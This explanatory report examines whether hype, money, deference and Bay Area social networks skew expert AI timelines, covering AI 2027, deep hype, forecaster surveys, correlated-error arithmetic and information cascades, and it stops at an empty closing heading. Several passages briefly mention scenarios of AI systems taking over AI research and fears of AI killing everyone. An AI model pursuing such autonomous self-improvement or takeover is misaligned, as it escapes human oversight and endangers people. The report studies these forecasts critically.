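# How Hype and Bay Area Technology Culture Shape Expert Forecasts of AI Progress

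## What does it mean to say that hype distorts AI forecasts?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence estimate when machines will reach some level of ability and what will follow. People in the field call a forecast of the date a timeline, and usually give it as a median year or as a probability by a given date. Many of the best-known timelines come from a small group of companies, researchers, funders and writers around San Francisco, and many of them are short. Critics think that money, like-minded colleagues and press attention in this setting push the dates earlier or make forecasters surer than they should be. Defenders reply that these people work closest to the technology and see the evidence first.

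Two publications from April 2025 show how far apart the views are. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and expect AI's large effects on the economy and society to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

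In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then set out what both sides accept. They agree that AI systems might outscore human experts on all the standard tests of the day by 2027 or 2028, and that the same systems might still fail at booking a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Their longer-term forecasts differ. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors gave 2030, 2035 and 2033 as their median years for "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI.

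Narayanan and *AI 2027* disagree about how to read test results. In slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan responds to the finding that AI can pass the bar exam by noting that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. *AI 2027* agrees that there is a gap between scores and useful work, but considers it smaller and treats some tests of AI research skill as good evidence of how soon AI could automate that research.

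### What a forecast commits its author to

A forecast's target may be a score on a named test, which anyone can check, or an economic effect, such as a jump in output or a fall in employment. Very often it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most or all cognitive work at human level. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. The one in OpenAI's charter is based on "most economically valuable work". The joint essay's "strong AGI" has to match top humans at learning, adapting and working alone, which is a higher bar. The forecasting site Metaculus needs criteria that a referee can apply, and those tend to set a lower bar.

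*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by its authors, separates three events that people often treat as one: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; businesses put it to use; and society measurably changes. The gaps can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. The lag for AI may be shorter, since software spreads faster than wiring, but the distinction explains how a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Wording alone can also change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people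 at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

Forecasts also differ in form. A median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A probability by a date is the chance the forecaster gives the event of happening by a chosen year. A scenario describes one path in detail, and its date need not be the author's best guess. When *AI 2027* appeared, for example, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for strong AGI, all later than the year in the title.

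Two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may agree on very little. One may mean an even chance that some laboratory will have a system able to do most office work, and the other near certainty that such systems will be on sale and replacing staff. Two forecasters who share a definition and a median can still differ over the rest of the distribution. If one puts a tenth of the probability after 2040 and the other puts a third there, they will give a government different advice.

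### Wrong, biased, overconfident or promotional

The complaint about hype tends to run together four faults that call for different evidence.

A forecast can turn out wrong by chance. Someone who gives each of several events an 80% chance should expect about one in five not to happen, so a single miss is weak evidence about the forecaster's judgment.

Bias is error in a predictable direction. Over many milestones, about half should arrive before the forecaster's median year and half after it. If four in five arrive after it, the forecasts tend to be too early, and a reader can correct for this by moving the dates later.

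Overconfidence means being surer of a forecast than is justified. If a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, such as 2028 to 2036, about four in five should contain the true date. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow, even if the true date falls before the range as often as after it. Shifting the dates won't fix this, so the reader has to widen the ranges.

Sceptics can make both errors too. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), on the use of AI in democratic debate, describes overclaiming and underclaiming as opposite dangers, and counts both enthusiasts and people who fear that AI will end humanity as overclaimers.

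Nobody can yet measure either fault in forecasts of AGI, which matter most. Sarma and colleagues point out that none of these forecasts has resolved, so there is no record to score. Forecasters have records on nearer-term questions, such as whether a model will reach a given score on a test by a given year, but accuracy on those may not predict accuracy on a vaguer, longer-term question.

Promotional statements often can't be scored for accuracy the way forecasts can. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving "almost" a solved problem in 2015, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2017 that "we can realize this vision right now". Neither remark includes a probability or a definition of failure. But some promotional statements can be checked. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic told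 the US government that it expected powerful AI systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic sells AI systems and has an interest in the claim, but outsiders can check it against the dates given.

### Hype and deep hype

Thais defines AI hype as any claim about what a system can do, or any description of it, that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Her strict standard for support requires well-designed, reproducible research, a result that holds outside the original experiment, and exact wording. For example, reporting that a model understands language because it scored highly on a multiple-choice test goes beyond the finding.

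Thais's test works well for claims about existing systems but less well for forecasts, since nobody can run a reproducible experiment on 2035. She does apply it to forecasts, calling the expectation of AGI in the near future perhaps the most widespread belief about AI that lacks scientific grounding. But "no AGI before 2075" would fail her test as badly as "AGI by 2028". For forecasts, it makes more sense to treat hype as a matter of degree, and to define it as claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them, whether or not the speaker believes them. For example, thin evidence can justify a 20% chance of AGI by some date, but not a 95% chance.

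The clause about belief matters because sincerity is hard to judge from outside. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical study of how researchers apply human words to machines, concedes that it is sometimes unclear whether researchers mean those words literally. It also helps to distinguish a forecast's tone from the amount of coverage it gets. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026) calls an exaggerated or sensational manner of speaking "semantic" hype and a large wave of media coverage "discursive" hype. A forecast can have either without the other, as when a cautious forecast receives enormous coverage.

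Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that hype about AGI differs from ordinary hype. Ordinary hype is short-lived. Investors hurry in because the opportunity seems brief, and disappointment often follows when the product falls short. "Deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Because no one can check that promise now, it can keep attracting money and attention for far longer. On this account, vagueness also helps because people who promise a general technology can rename it or change the goal, while a company whose single-purpose product fails has little to fall back on.

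This theoretical paper draws on public statements and documents from leading figures in AGI, and it does not test whether anyone's forecast dates are too early. Its central criterion also fits some claims better than others. A promise that AGI will one day cure all disease is hard to refute, whereas a median forecast of 2030 will not stay hard to refute for long. The shorter and more precise a timeline is, the less it resembles deep hype, even when it sounds more extravagant. Moreover, no long-range forecast can be checked today, including the sceptical forecast of fifty more years of human advantage.

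### Promises that help to come true

Sociologists were studying technological promises years before the current AI companies made theirs, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente's 1993 work is an early landmark, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is a standard reference. Researchers in the field study the effects of predictions rather than whether they are true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this as a move from looking into the future to looking at it.

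The main finding is that a promise can help bring about what it describes. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies this idea to essays by people at the frontier of AGI development, and lists investment, talent and legitimacy as the conditions that a promise creates. For example, someone announces that a technology is near, and investors pay for equipment, able people change careers, and competitors join in for fear of being left behind. Progress then comes faster than it would have without the announcement. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips and became the schedule the whole industry planned around. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

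Forecasts can influence the events they predict, which makes it harder to tell from the outcome whether hype distorted them. A forecast based on little except enthusiasm might still come true because that enthusiasm led investors to fund the data centres. Its success would not show that the forecaster had good evidence at the time. A frightening forecast might prompt regulation that delays the event, and then look like an exaggeration.

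However, well-funded research can still fail. Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s, after advances in genetic engineering, one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Researchers concentrated on one violent form of rejection and assumed the rest would be straightforward, but they then encountered other immune barriers. By 2003 the interviewees found their old hopes naive, though some immediately added that stem cells would be different.

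### The suspected channels, and the other explanation

Critics have proposed several ways the Bay Area setting could affect forecasts. One is a selection effect, a difference that comes from who joins a group or is heard, rather than from how membership affects them. People who expect AI to change everything soon have more reason to work on it, so a company's staff may hold short timelines because of who applied.

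Copying can also distort forecasts. Deference means adopting someone's forecast because of who holds it, without checking the argument. When many people defer in turn and stop adding their own evidence, the result is an information cascade, and ten forecasts may then contain only as much evidence as two independent ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

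Money may influence the forecaster or the audience. Thais argues that funders who want quick returns tempt researchers to exaggerate the speed and novelty of their work. Sarma and colleagues argue that the companies that invest most often have the boldest timelines, so their spending cannot independently confirm their forecasts.

The press can distort readers' impression of expert forecasts without changing what forecasters think. If editors prefer dramatic predictions, readers see the extreme forecasts and mistake them for typical ones.

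Formal models are also suspect because they can turn guesses into a precise-looking date. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated when the computing power available for AI would match an anchor such as the capacity of the human brain. Estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to the biological inputs can move the estimated date by decades. Critics make a similar complaint about models that extrapolate economic growth.

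A simpler competing explanation is that insiders know more. Insiders here are people who work at AI companies or in the research, safety and funding circles close to them. Company staff use systems before release and can see how much of their own research those systems are doing. Sarma and colleagues say the laboratories hold the most informative data on this, such as internal productivity figures.

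Insiders can misjudge a technology too. Brown and Michael use Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", in which the scientists who produce a result know its weak points and stay cautious, outsiders with other commitments also doubt it, and the people in between, who use the result but didn't produce it, are the most certain. Scientists count as users when they are raising money. The evidence is a small set of interviews in one branch of medicine, but it suggests that insiders have quite different reasons for confidence, from the engineer who watches a model fail to the executive who presents it to investors. First-hand experience can also mislead. In a controlled trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

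Selection, copying, money and real knowledge may all shape forecasts at once, but some evidence could separate their effects. If insiders hold short timelines because of what they have seen in private, outsiders should move towards those timelines once the systems are public. A gap that remains after release needs another explanation. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* seem to show such a gap, since they agree about the next few years and differ about the decades after. Interviews with the same people before and after they join a company would show whether they arrived with short timelines or acquired them there, though they might have acquired them by learning something. Forecasts of dated milestones would also help, because better-informed people should be more accurate, while people influenced by hype should mostly err by predicting milestones too early.

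Individual careers offer weaker evidence. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, but he kept a short timeline. A salary from OpenAI cannot explain that, though his friends, readers or earlier convictions could. By November 2025 he, Lifland and Larsen had also moved their median forecasts two to four years later. People with something to sell rarely do that, so the change is evidence of their good faith, but it is weaker evidence about whether the new dates are right.

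Another test for distortion does not require waiting for AGI. Forecasters who weigh evidence properly cannot predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they could, they would have changed them already. Sarma and colleagues observe that prediction markets often shift quickly towards shorter timelines after a major model release. One such shift could be a sensible response to news. But if the markets' timelines shortened after every release and lengthened again in the quiet months between, traders would be reacting to excitement as well as evidence.

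## Who makes up the Bay Area AI community?

Few people who work on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area publish timelines. The small group behind the best-known forecasts works at a handful of companies, charities and research groups, mainly in San Francisco and Berkeley. Many have worked together, and some have lived together.

### From the Extropians to the AI companies

The community's earliest forerunners were the Extropians, a group of 1990s futurists who hoped humanity would settle space and create minds very different from its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, began with similar hopes. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten the arrival of AI, which he expected to be good for everyone. After studying the question more closely, he decided that AI could kill everyone, and he eventually renamed the institute the Machine Intelligence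 Research Institute (MIRI).

He wrote his most influential essays between 2006 and 2009, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. Their readers began to call themselves rationalists. They wanted to reason better and put numbers on uncertain beliefs, and they saw uncontrolled AI as the greatest danger. They met on web forums, mainly LessWrong, and later in shared houses around the Bay.

Before about 2012, the rationalists were marginal even within the Bay Area. The big companies and investors were further south, in Silicon Valley proper, and the programmers who chose San Francisco tended to be rebels who championed freedom of information online. The city's technology scene became more corporate from about 2012 to 2019, then went through two unsettled years, and AI took it over only in 2022. By then the rationalists had been arguing about AI for well over a decade, so today's investment boom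 can't have created their belief that AI would change everything, though it may have determined whose version of that belief got heard.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, began among philosophers at Oxford, separately from the rationalists. The two movements grew close around 2015, as machine learning advanced, and effective altruism brought donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had funded nearly every AI safety initiative by 2024. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million and received a board seat. The foundation's head was engaged at the time to Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

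People's careers also link these institutions. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace started AI Impacts in 2014 as an offshoot of MIRI, and it later ran widely cited surveys of AI researchers. Christiano then worked at OpenAI for some years and left to found a non-profit that tested OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour. The testing team became METR, the group that ran the trial of programmers and their AI tools. Xataka's *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a shared office in Berkeley called Constellation as the network's physical hub. Many of Anthropic's founders and first employees came from this network, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), used to work at MIRI. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from effective altruism.

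The company that builds an AI model, the group that tests it, the foundation that pays for the testing and the group that surveys experts about the results may all have staff who once worked together. These ties make it hard to find an independent second opinion, but they don't make anyone's forecast wrong. They also don't show whether views spread among the people they connect.

### One culture or several?

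Outsiders often treat these movements as a single ideology. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for them, from transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a book reviewed in Lawfare, Adam Becker also groups longtermists, rationalists and believers in the Singularity into one sprawling culture centred on the Bay Area.

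Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* distinguishes between movements that the label groups together. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Longtermists think that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Brennan says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. The essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the AI safety scene, so it is an insider's defence.

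Brennan concedes to the critics that people who disagree sharply about AI can still share basic assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to end in human extinction, while Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delay will cost lives. Both assume that the human mind is nothing unique, that AI is among the most important technologies for the future, and that the world will become very strange very quickly. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything except the premises of liberal democracy, and adds that people who mostly talk to those who share their outlook can easily overlook its controversial assumptions.

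A campaigner who fears AI and an investor who profits from it may both expect rapid progress because they took that expectation from the same conversations. Their forecasts look independent because the two want opposite things, so the shared source matters when someone cites their agreement as evidence.

They still have real disagreements, even within a single camp. At one of Grace's dinners in Berkeley in late 2023, a guest put the chance that AI will kill everyone at well above 80%. Grace would say only that it was between 10% and 90%.

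### The mood in 2026

The Curve is a yearly conference that brings a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists to Lighthaven, the rationalists' venue in Berkeley. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) found the conference friendly on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. He guessed that the median age of the researchers and company staff was about 30.

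One panel opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the code at an AI company in early 2027, run most of the experiments by the middle of the year and set the research agenda by its end. Most of the people Pariser spoke to seemed to find this timeline plausible. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs the research centre CSET, gave a longer timeline of perhaps five to ten years for a "minimum viable superintelligence" that could work alone for long periods, keep learning and hand tasks to copies of itself. She also remarked that what counts as a long timeline has changed.

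Many of the participants wanted to slow AI development. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, pressed panellists to support a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems. Two debaters argued over whether Congress or the insurance market should set the pace. People who sell a product don't usually campaign for limits on it, so describing the whole community as salesmen doesn't fit what Pariser saw.

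Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* describes a smaller gathering, where a couple of dozen people picnicked in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss calls for a slowdown. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, called safety an engineering problem. Elliot Callender, who had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month, strongly disagreed and wanted advanced AI development to stop completely. Matthew Khoriaty, who favoured heavy regulation, had turned down an Amazon job that paid nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship that paid a third as much.

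Callender also told Marketplace that he now crosses the road in front of moving cars, because saving ten seconds is worth a one-in-100-million chance of being hit if he has little time left anyway. His arithmetic is right, given his assumptions. That chance of losing forty years of life means an average loss of about 13 seconds, and the same chance of losing ten years means a loss of about three. Choices like his and Khoriaty's are good evidence that people sincerely believe their timelines, but not that the timelines are right. Someone who has given up a career because of a forecast may also find it harder to revise.

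In *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, Oreskovic (2026), Fortune's technology editor, describes living inside San Francisco's "reality distortion field". He lists billboards urging employers to stop hiring humans, fights between humanoid robots in a former mattress showroom, and a start-up that wants to connect brains to computers with nanoparticles taken through the nose. The city has seen irrational exuberance before, but he thinks this boom differs from the dotcom years, when investors had to guess whether a business would work, because now even the people who build the models admit that they don't really know how the models work. He believes this explains much of the disorientation.

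Reports like these describe a mood, which isn't a measure of bias. A visitor would see a room full of frightened researchers whether progress really was about to accelerate or the researchers had frightened one another. Visitors also choose what to notice. In *Public hands*, Thornton (2026) describes going to Lighthaven for "anthropology", her and a friend's code for doing something disturbing, and being struck by the soft hands of people enjoying a world they had made for themselves. Pariser warns that he saw only a small part of the conference and that his own interests shaped his account. The conference's rules also kept many speakers anonymous, so nobody can later score their predictions.

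### The rest of the Bay Area

The people who attend The Curve are not representative of those who live nearby. The Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI* (2026) found Bay Area residents as conflicted about AI as the rest of the country. While OpenAI showed its latest assistants to developers in San Francisco, protesters outside were dressed as killer robots. At a community technology event in Oakland that week, an 81-year-old woman asked for help removing Google's Gemini from her devices.

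*Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), which covered 1,601 adults across the state in June and July 2025, found some regional differences. Among people with jobs, 55% in the Bay Area used AI at work daily or occasionally, compared with 44% statewide, and 61% expected to use it more in future, compared with 48% statewide. Bay Area residents were also more likely to call AI very important to the nation's economic growth (35% against 27%). But fewer than half of adults in every region expected AI to improve the state's economy over the next three years.

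The survey's margin of error, 3.4 percentage points, applies to the whole sample. About a fifth of Californians live in the Bay Area. If they made up a similar share of the respondents, the margin for the region would be closer to eight points, and wider still for questions asked only of workers. The gaps are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain. The region's high salaries may account for part of the difference, since 55% of workers earning over $100,000 statewide used AI at work, the same share as in the Bay Area.

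Bay Area residents used AI more than other Californians, and they were both more enthusiastic and more worried about it. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) reports that they were more concerned about bias, harmful content, invented answers and declining quality of work, although it gives no percentages for these gaps. They were less likely, however, to think that AI would reduce the number of jobs. Klaus and Baldassare attribute both the hopes and the worries to greater use. This explanation is plausible, and it counts against the idea that living near AI companies simply makes people credulous. But the worries are about faults in today's products, and someone could hold any of these opinions alongside any timeline for AGI.

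### Does San Francisco see the future first?

"You can see the future first in San Francisco," wrote Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published that June. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He estimated that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He argued that they deserved a hearing because they had trusted the trend lines when others called them crazy, and had correctly predicted the advances of the previous few years. Fortune (2025) likened his ambition to that of George Kennan, the diplomat whose "Long Telegram" alerted American leaders to the Soviet threat.

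Insiders who claim to see what is coming before others do could mean that they have evidence others lack, or that they interpret the same evidence better. Aschenbrenner's closing note mostly supports the second reading. He writes that although he used to work at OpenAI, everything in the essay is based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip".

His main forecast, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", bears this out. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing roughly threefold a year, and that better algorithms were providing another threefold gain. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about tenfold each year and ten-thousandfold over four years. He also expected progress from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. In his view, the four years from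 GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school pupil, so four more years at the same pace should bring another jump of the same size.

An outsider could have done this calculation. The doubtful step is converting computing power into years of schooling, and then into the ability to do most human work. Working at OpenAI gives no one special authority on that step.

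Insiders did have other evidence in 2024, from unreleased models, unpublished experiments and their colleagues' use of AI. They also heard about investment plans early. Aschenbrenner describes how local discussion moved within a year from $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion clusters and then trillion-dollar ones. Such knowledge is useful, but most of it stays useful only briefly. People who try a model six months before its release learn where the trend will stand in six months, which adds one point to a curve that everyone else can also draw. They learn much less about where the curve will be in 2030. Plans for future clusters reach further ahead, but companies can cancel them.

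An unpublished method is different because it can change the slope of the curve. *Situational Awareness* may contain an example. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of the essay on a personal blog, it forecast that models would improve by doing more processing while they produce an answer. OpenAI released o1, a model that works this way, later in 2024. A reader can't tell whether Aschenbrenner had worked this out from public research or heard it as gossip. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also found his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, which is roughly what one would expect if being in San Francisco helps people understand the AI industry but gives them no special insight into governments.

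Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations, but warned that it relied on "lots of speculation and projection". The essay's acknowledgements suggest who took part in those conversations. Aschenbrenner thanks the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, among others, for discussions that formed his views. When the essay came out, Patel told Aschenbrenner on his podcast that he had learned much of what he knew about AI from three people, including Douglas and Aschenbrenner. Someone who heard the same outlook from Patel, Douglas and Aschenbrenner might mistake it for three independent opinions.

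### Disagreement within the community

Despite these ties, the community has never agreed on one timeline for AI progress. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, recorded a conversation about why their timelines differed so much. They compared their forecasts of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett, who had some of the shortest timelines at Epoch, guessed that those of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were about three times shorter than his own. Erdil recalled that in a November 2023 debate, his timelines and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had differed by a factor of about ten.

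A tenfold spread is evidence against the idea that the community thinks alike. But Barnett suggested that Erdil expected slower progress than most people who discuss the subject in San Francisco, so the spread doesn't show how common long timelines are there.

They both doubted Amodei's image of AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", because scientific research is a small part of the economy. They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work, such as organising people, making things and maintaining them. This helps explain why Erdil could watch AI master difficult mathematics without changing his timeline much.

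Erdil starts with chess, where computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power, counting gains from better software, to improve from ordinary club player to world champion. Human players span the same range with brains of similar size, which suggests to Erdil that evolution never optimised people for chess. By contrast, nearly everyone can handle objects and adjust a plan when something goes wrong. Evolution has probably optimised people heavily for skills that vary so little between them, so those skills should be difficult to reproduce in machines. AI systems at the time seemed to fit this pattern. They ranked among the best humans in programming contests, but Anthropic's Claude had taken about 72 hours to get out of a single cave in a Pokémon game, even though its training data included walkthroughs of the game.

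Barnett agreed with much of this reasoning but still expected faster progress. The evidence has also changed since they spoke. At the 2026 conference in Berkeley, Pariser found people worrying about swarms of AI agents.

Erdil admitted that some of his 2023 forecasts had been too cautious. AI's mathematical ability and the leading companies' revenue had both grown faster than he expected, and he considered the revenue error more important. His median estimate of the time until AI could do any job a person can do remotely had fallen from 40 years to 30. Barnett asked whether someone who keeps revising in the same direction ought to "update all the way" and adopt the shorter timeline at once. Erdil replied that he wasn't sure he had changed his mind often enough to call it a bias.

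## How can a small community become more confident than its evidence allows?

Someone who hears three friends predict AGI by 2035 will probably feel surer of it than someone who hears one. How much surer they ought to be depends on where the friends got their estimates. Suppose a newcomer starts with even odds, and each friend puts the chance at 75%, or odds of three to one. If each friend also started with even odds and then found separate evidence, the newcomer should multiply the three friends' odds together, which gives 27 to one, or 96%. But if all three took their figure from the same essay, the newcomer has learned only what is in that essay and should stop at 75%. Going up to 96% would be double counting, or treating one piece of evidence as several.

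In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sam Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted an AI timeline had worked one out for themselves, and that everyone's knowledge might come from the same, say, ten people. If so, people would hold their timelines too firmly, groups of friends would converge on a date for no good reason, and the community might come to think it had more or less settled the question.

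A reader replied with a case from 2018, when more than a dozen people had told the reader that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. The reader spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others like them and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. As the reader remembers it, AI passed the threshold about a year later, as Hassabis had forecast. But the people who repeated his forecast had added no evidence to it.

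Clarke's post also advertised a survey, which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered in October 2022. The results came out in March 2023. Respondents named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors*, and the respondents themselves, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone ranked lower. The survey's organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so these five people may represent fewer than five separate sources.

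These results support a weaker version of Clarke's suspicion. Anyone could take part, so the 91 respondents may not be typical of the forums' users, let alone of AI researchers. Many said they relied on their own judgement, but people don't always know whether they are doing that. One respondent later admitted that they had probably claimed an independent view when they had mostly confusion, some objections to other people's methods, and beliefs absorbed from the people around them.

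Hearing technical arguments doesn't fully solve the problem. Another reader of Clarke's post pointed out that someone who hears "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may think they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. They also hear only the arguments somebody chose to pass on.

### What fifty forecasts are worth

A standard formula shows how much overlapping opinions are worth. Suppose that n forecasters are equally good and that their errors have an average correlation of c. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The average of their forecasts is then as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasts:

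n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is its expected squared error if the forecasts are not biased. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging n forecasts divides the variance by n. Correlated errors cancel less. If each forecaster's error has correlation c with each of the n − 1 others, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)c times what it would be with independent errors. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number of independent forecasts.

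Fifty forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasts (50 / 30.4). The 0.6 is only an illustration, because AGI timelines have no track record for measuring the correlation.

| Number of forecasts | Worth if c = 0 | Worth if c = 0.2 | Worth if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 500 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Adding more people from the same circle hardly helps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 have a higher effective number than 500 whose errors have a correlation of 0.6.

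Anyone who overlooks the correlation between forecasters' errors will be overconfident. If a single forecast is typically off by ten years, the average of 50 independent forecasts should be off by about 1.4 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average should be off by nearly eight years. A range calculated as if the forecasts were independent would therefore be about five and a half times too narrow.

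Double counting can explain why a community is too sure of its timeline, but a bias towards early dates needs another cause. People who share a source inherit its errors, whether those make its dates too early or too late. In 2022, the most popular person to defer to was Cotra, whose forecast was fairly late. One of Clarke's respondents remembered it as 2040 or 2050, and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away.

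### How sensible people copy a mistake

People can copy one another into a shared error even if each of them reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence and can see what the people before them chose, but not why. A cascade begins when someone's best choice, whatever their own evidence suggests, is to follow the others.

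Suppose the question is whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and that yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each person's private evidence points to the right answer two times in three. Ana speaks first and reports what her evidence suggests. Ben does the same, and they agree. The chance that both are right is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. Being right is therefore four times as likely as being wrong, so when two such people agree, they are wrong one time in five.

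Chloe speaks next, and her evidence points the other way. On its own it would justify odds of two to one against Ana and Ben's answer, but the odds in their favour are already four to one, so she agrees with them. Dev knows that Chloe would have agreed whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. That puts him in the same position as Chloe, so he agrees too, and so does everyone after him. A hundred people may end up giving the same answer because of evidence that two of them had.

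Bikhchandani and colleagues use a slightly different rule, under which a person tosses a coin if their evidence balances the earlier choices. Ben's agreement is then less informative, because it might have come from a coin toss. Under this rule, with evidence that is right two times in three, the group eventually settles on the wrong answer two times in seven. By contrast, if 101 people each voted on their own evidence alone, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Even if private evidence is barely better than guessing, there is a more than 99.9% chance that a cascade has begun after ten people.

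In the model, people can escape a cascade if they see each other's evidence as well as their choices. Others could then take Chloe's contrary evidence into account, and enough evidence like hers would eventually change the group's answer. Sharing only a forecast, such as "median 2040", is therefore riskier than sharing it with the evidence and reasoning behind it.

AI forecasters are better placed than the people in the cascade model because they give dates and probabilities, which carry more information than a yes or no. Many also publish their reasons and revise them. The poor use of information described in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) is a result from theoretical models, and it does not show that a cascade has taken place among AI forecasters.

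Cascades are also fragile because they depend on so little evidence that a little new public information can reverse them. A community that had settled on a date this way might swing sharply after a single report. A sudden swing is only weak evidence of a cascade, though, because a community that had weighed everything carefully might also swing if the report was important enough.

### Pressure, selection and early deadlines

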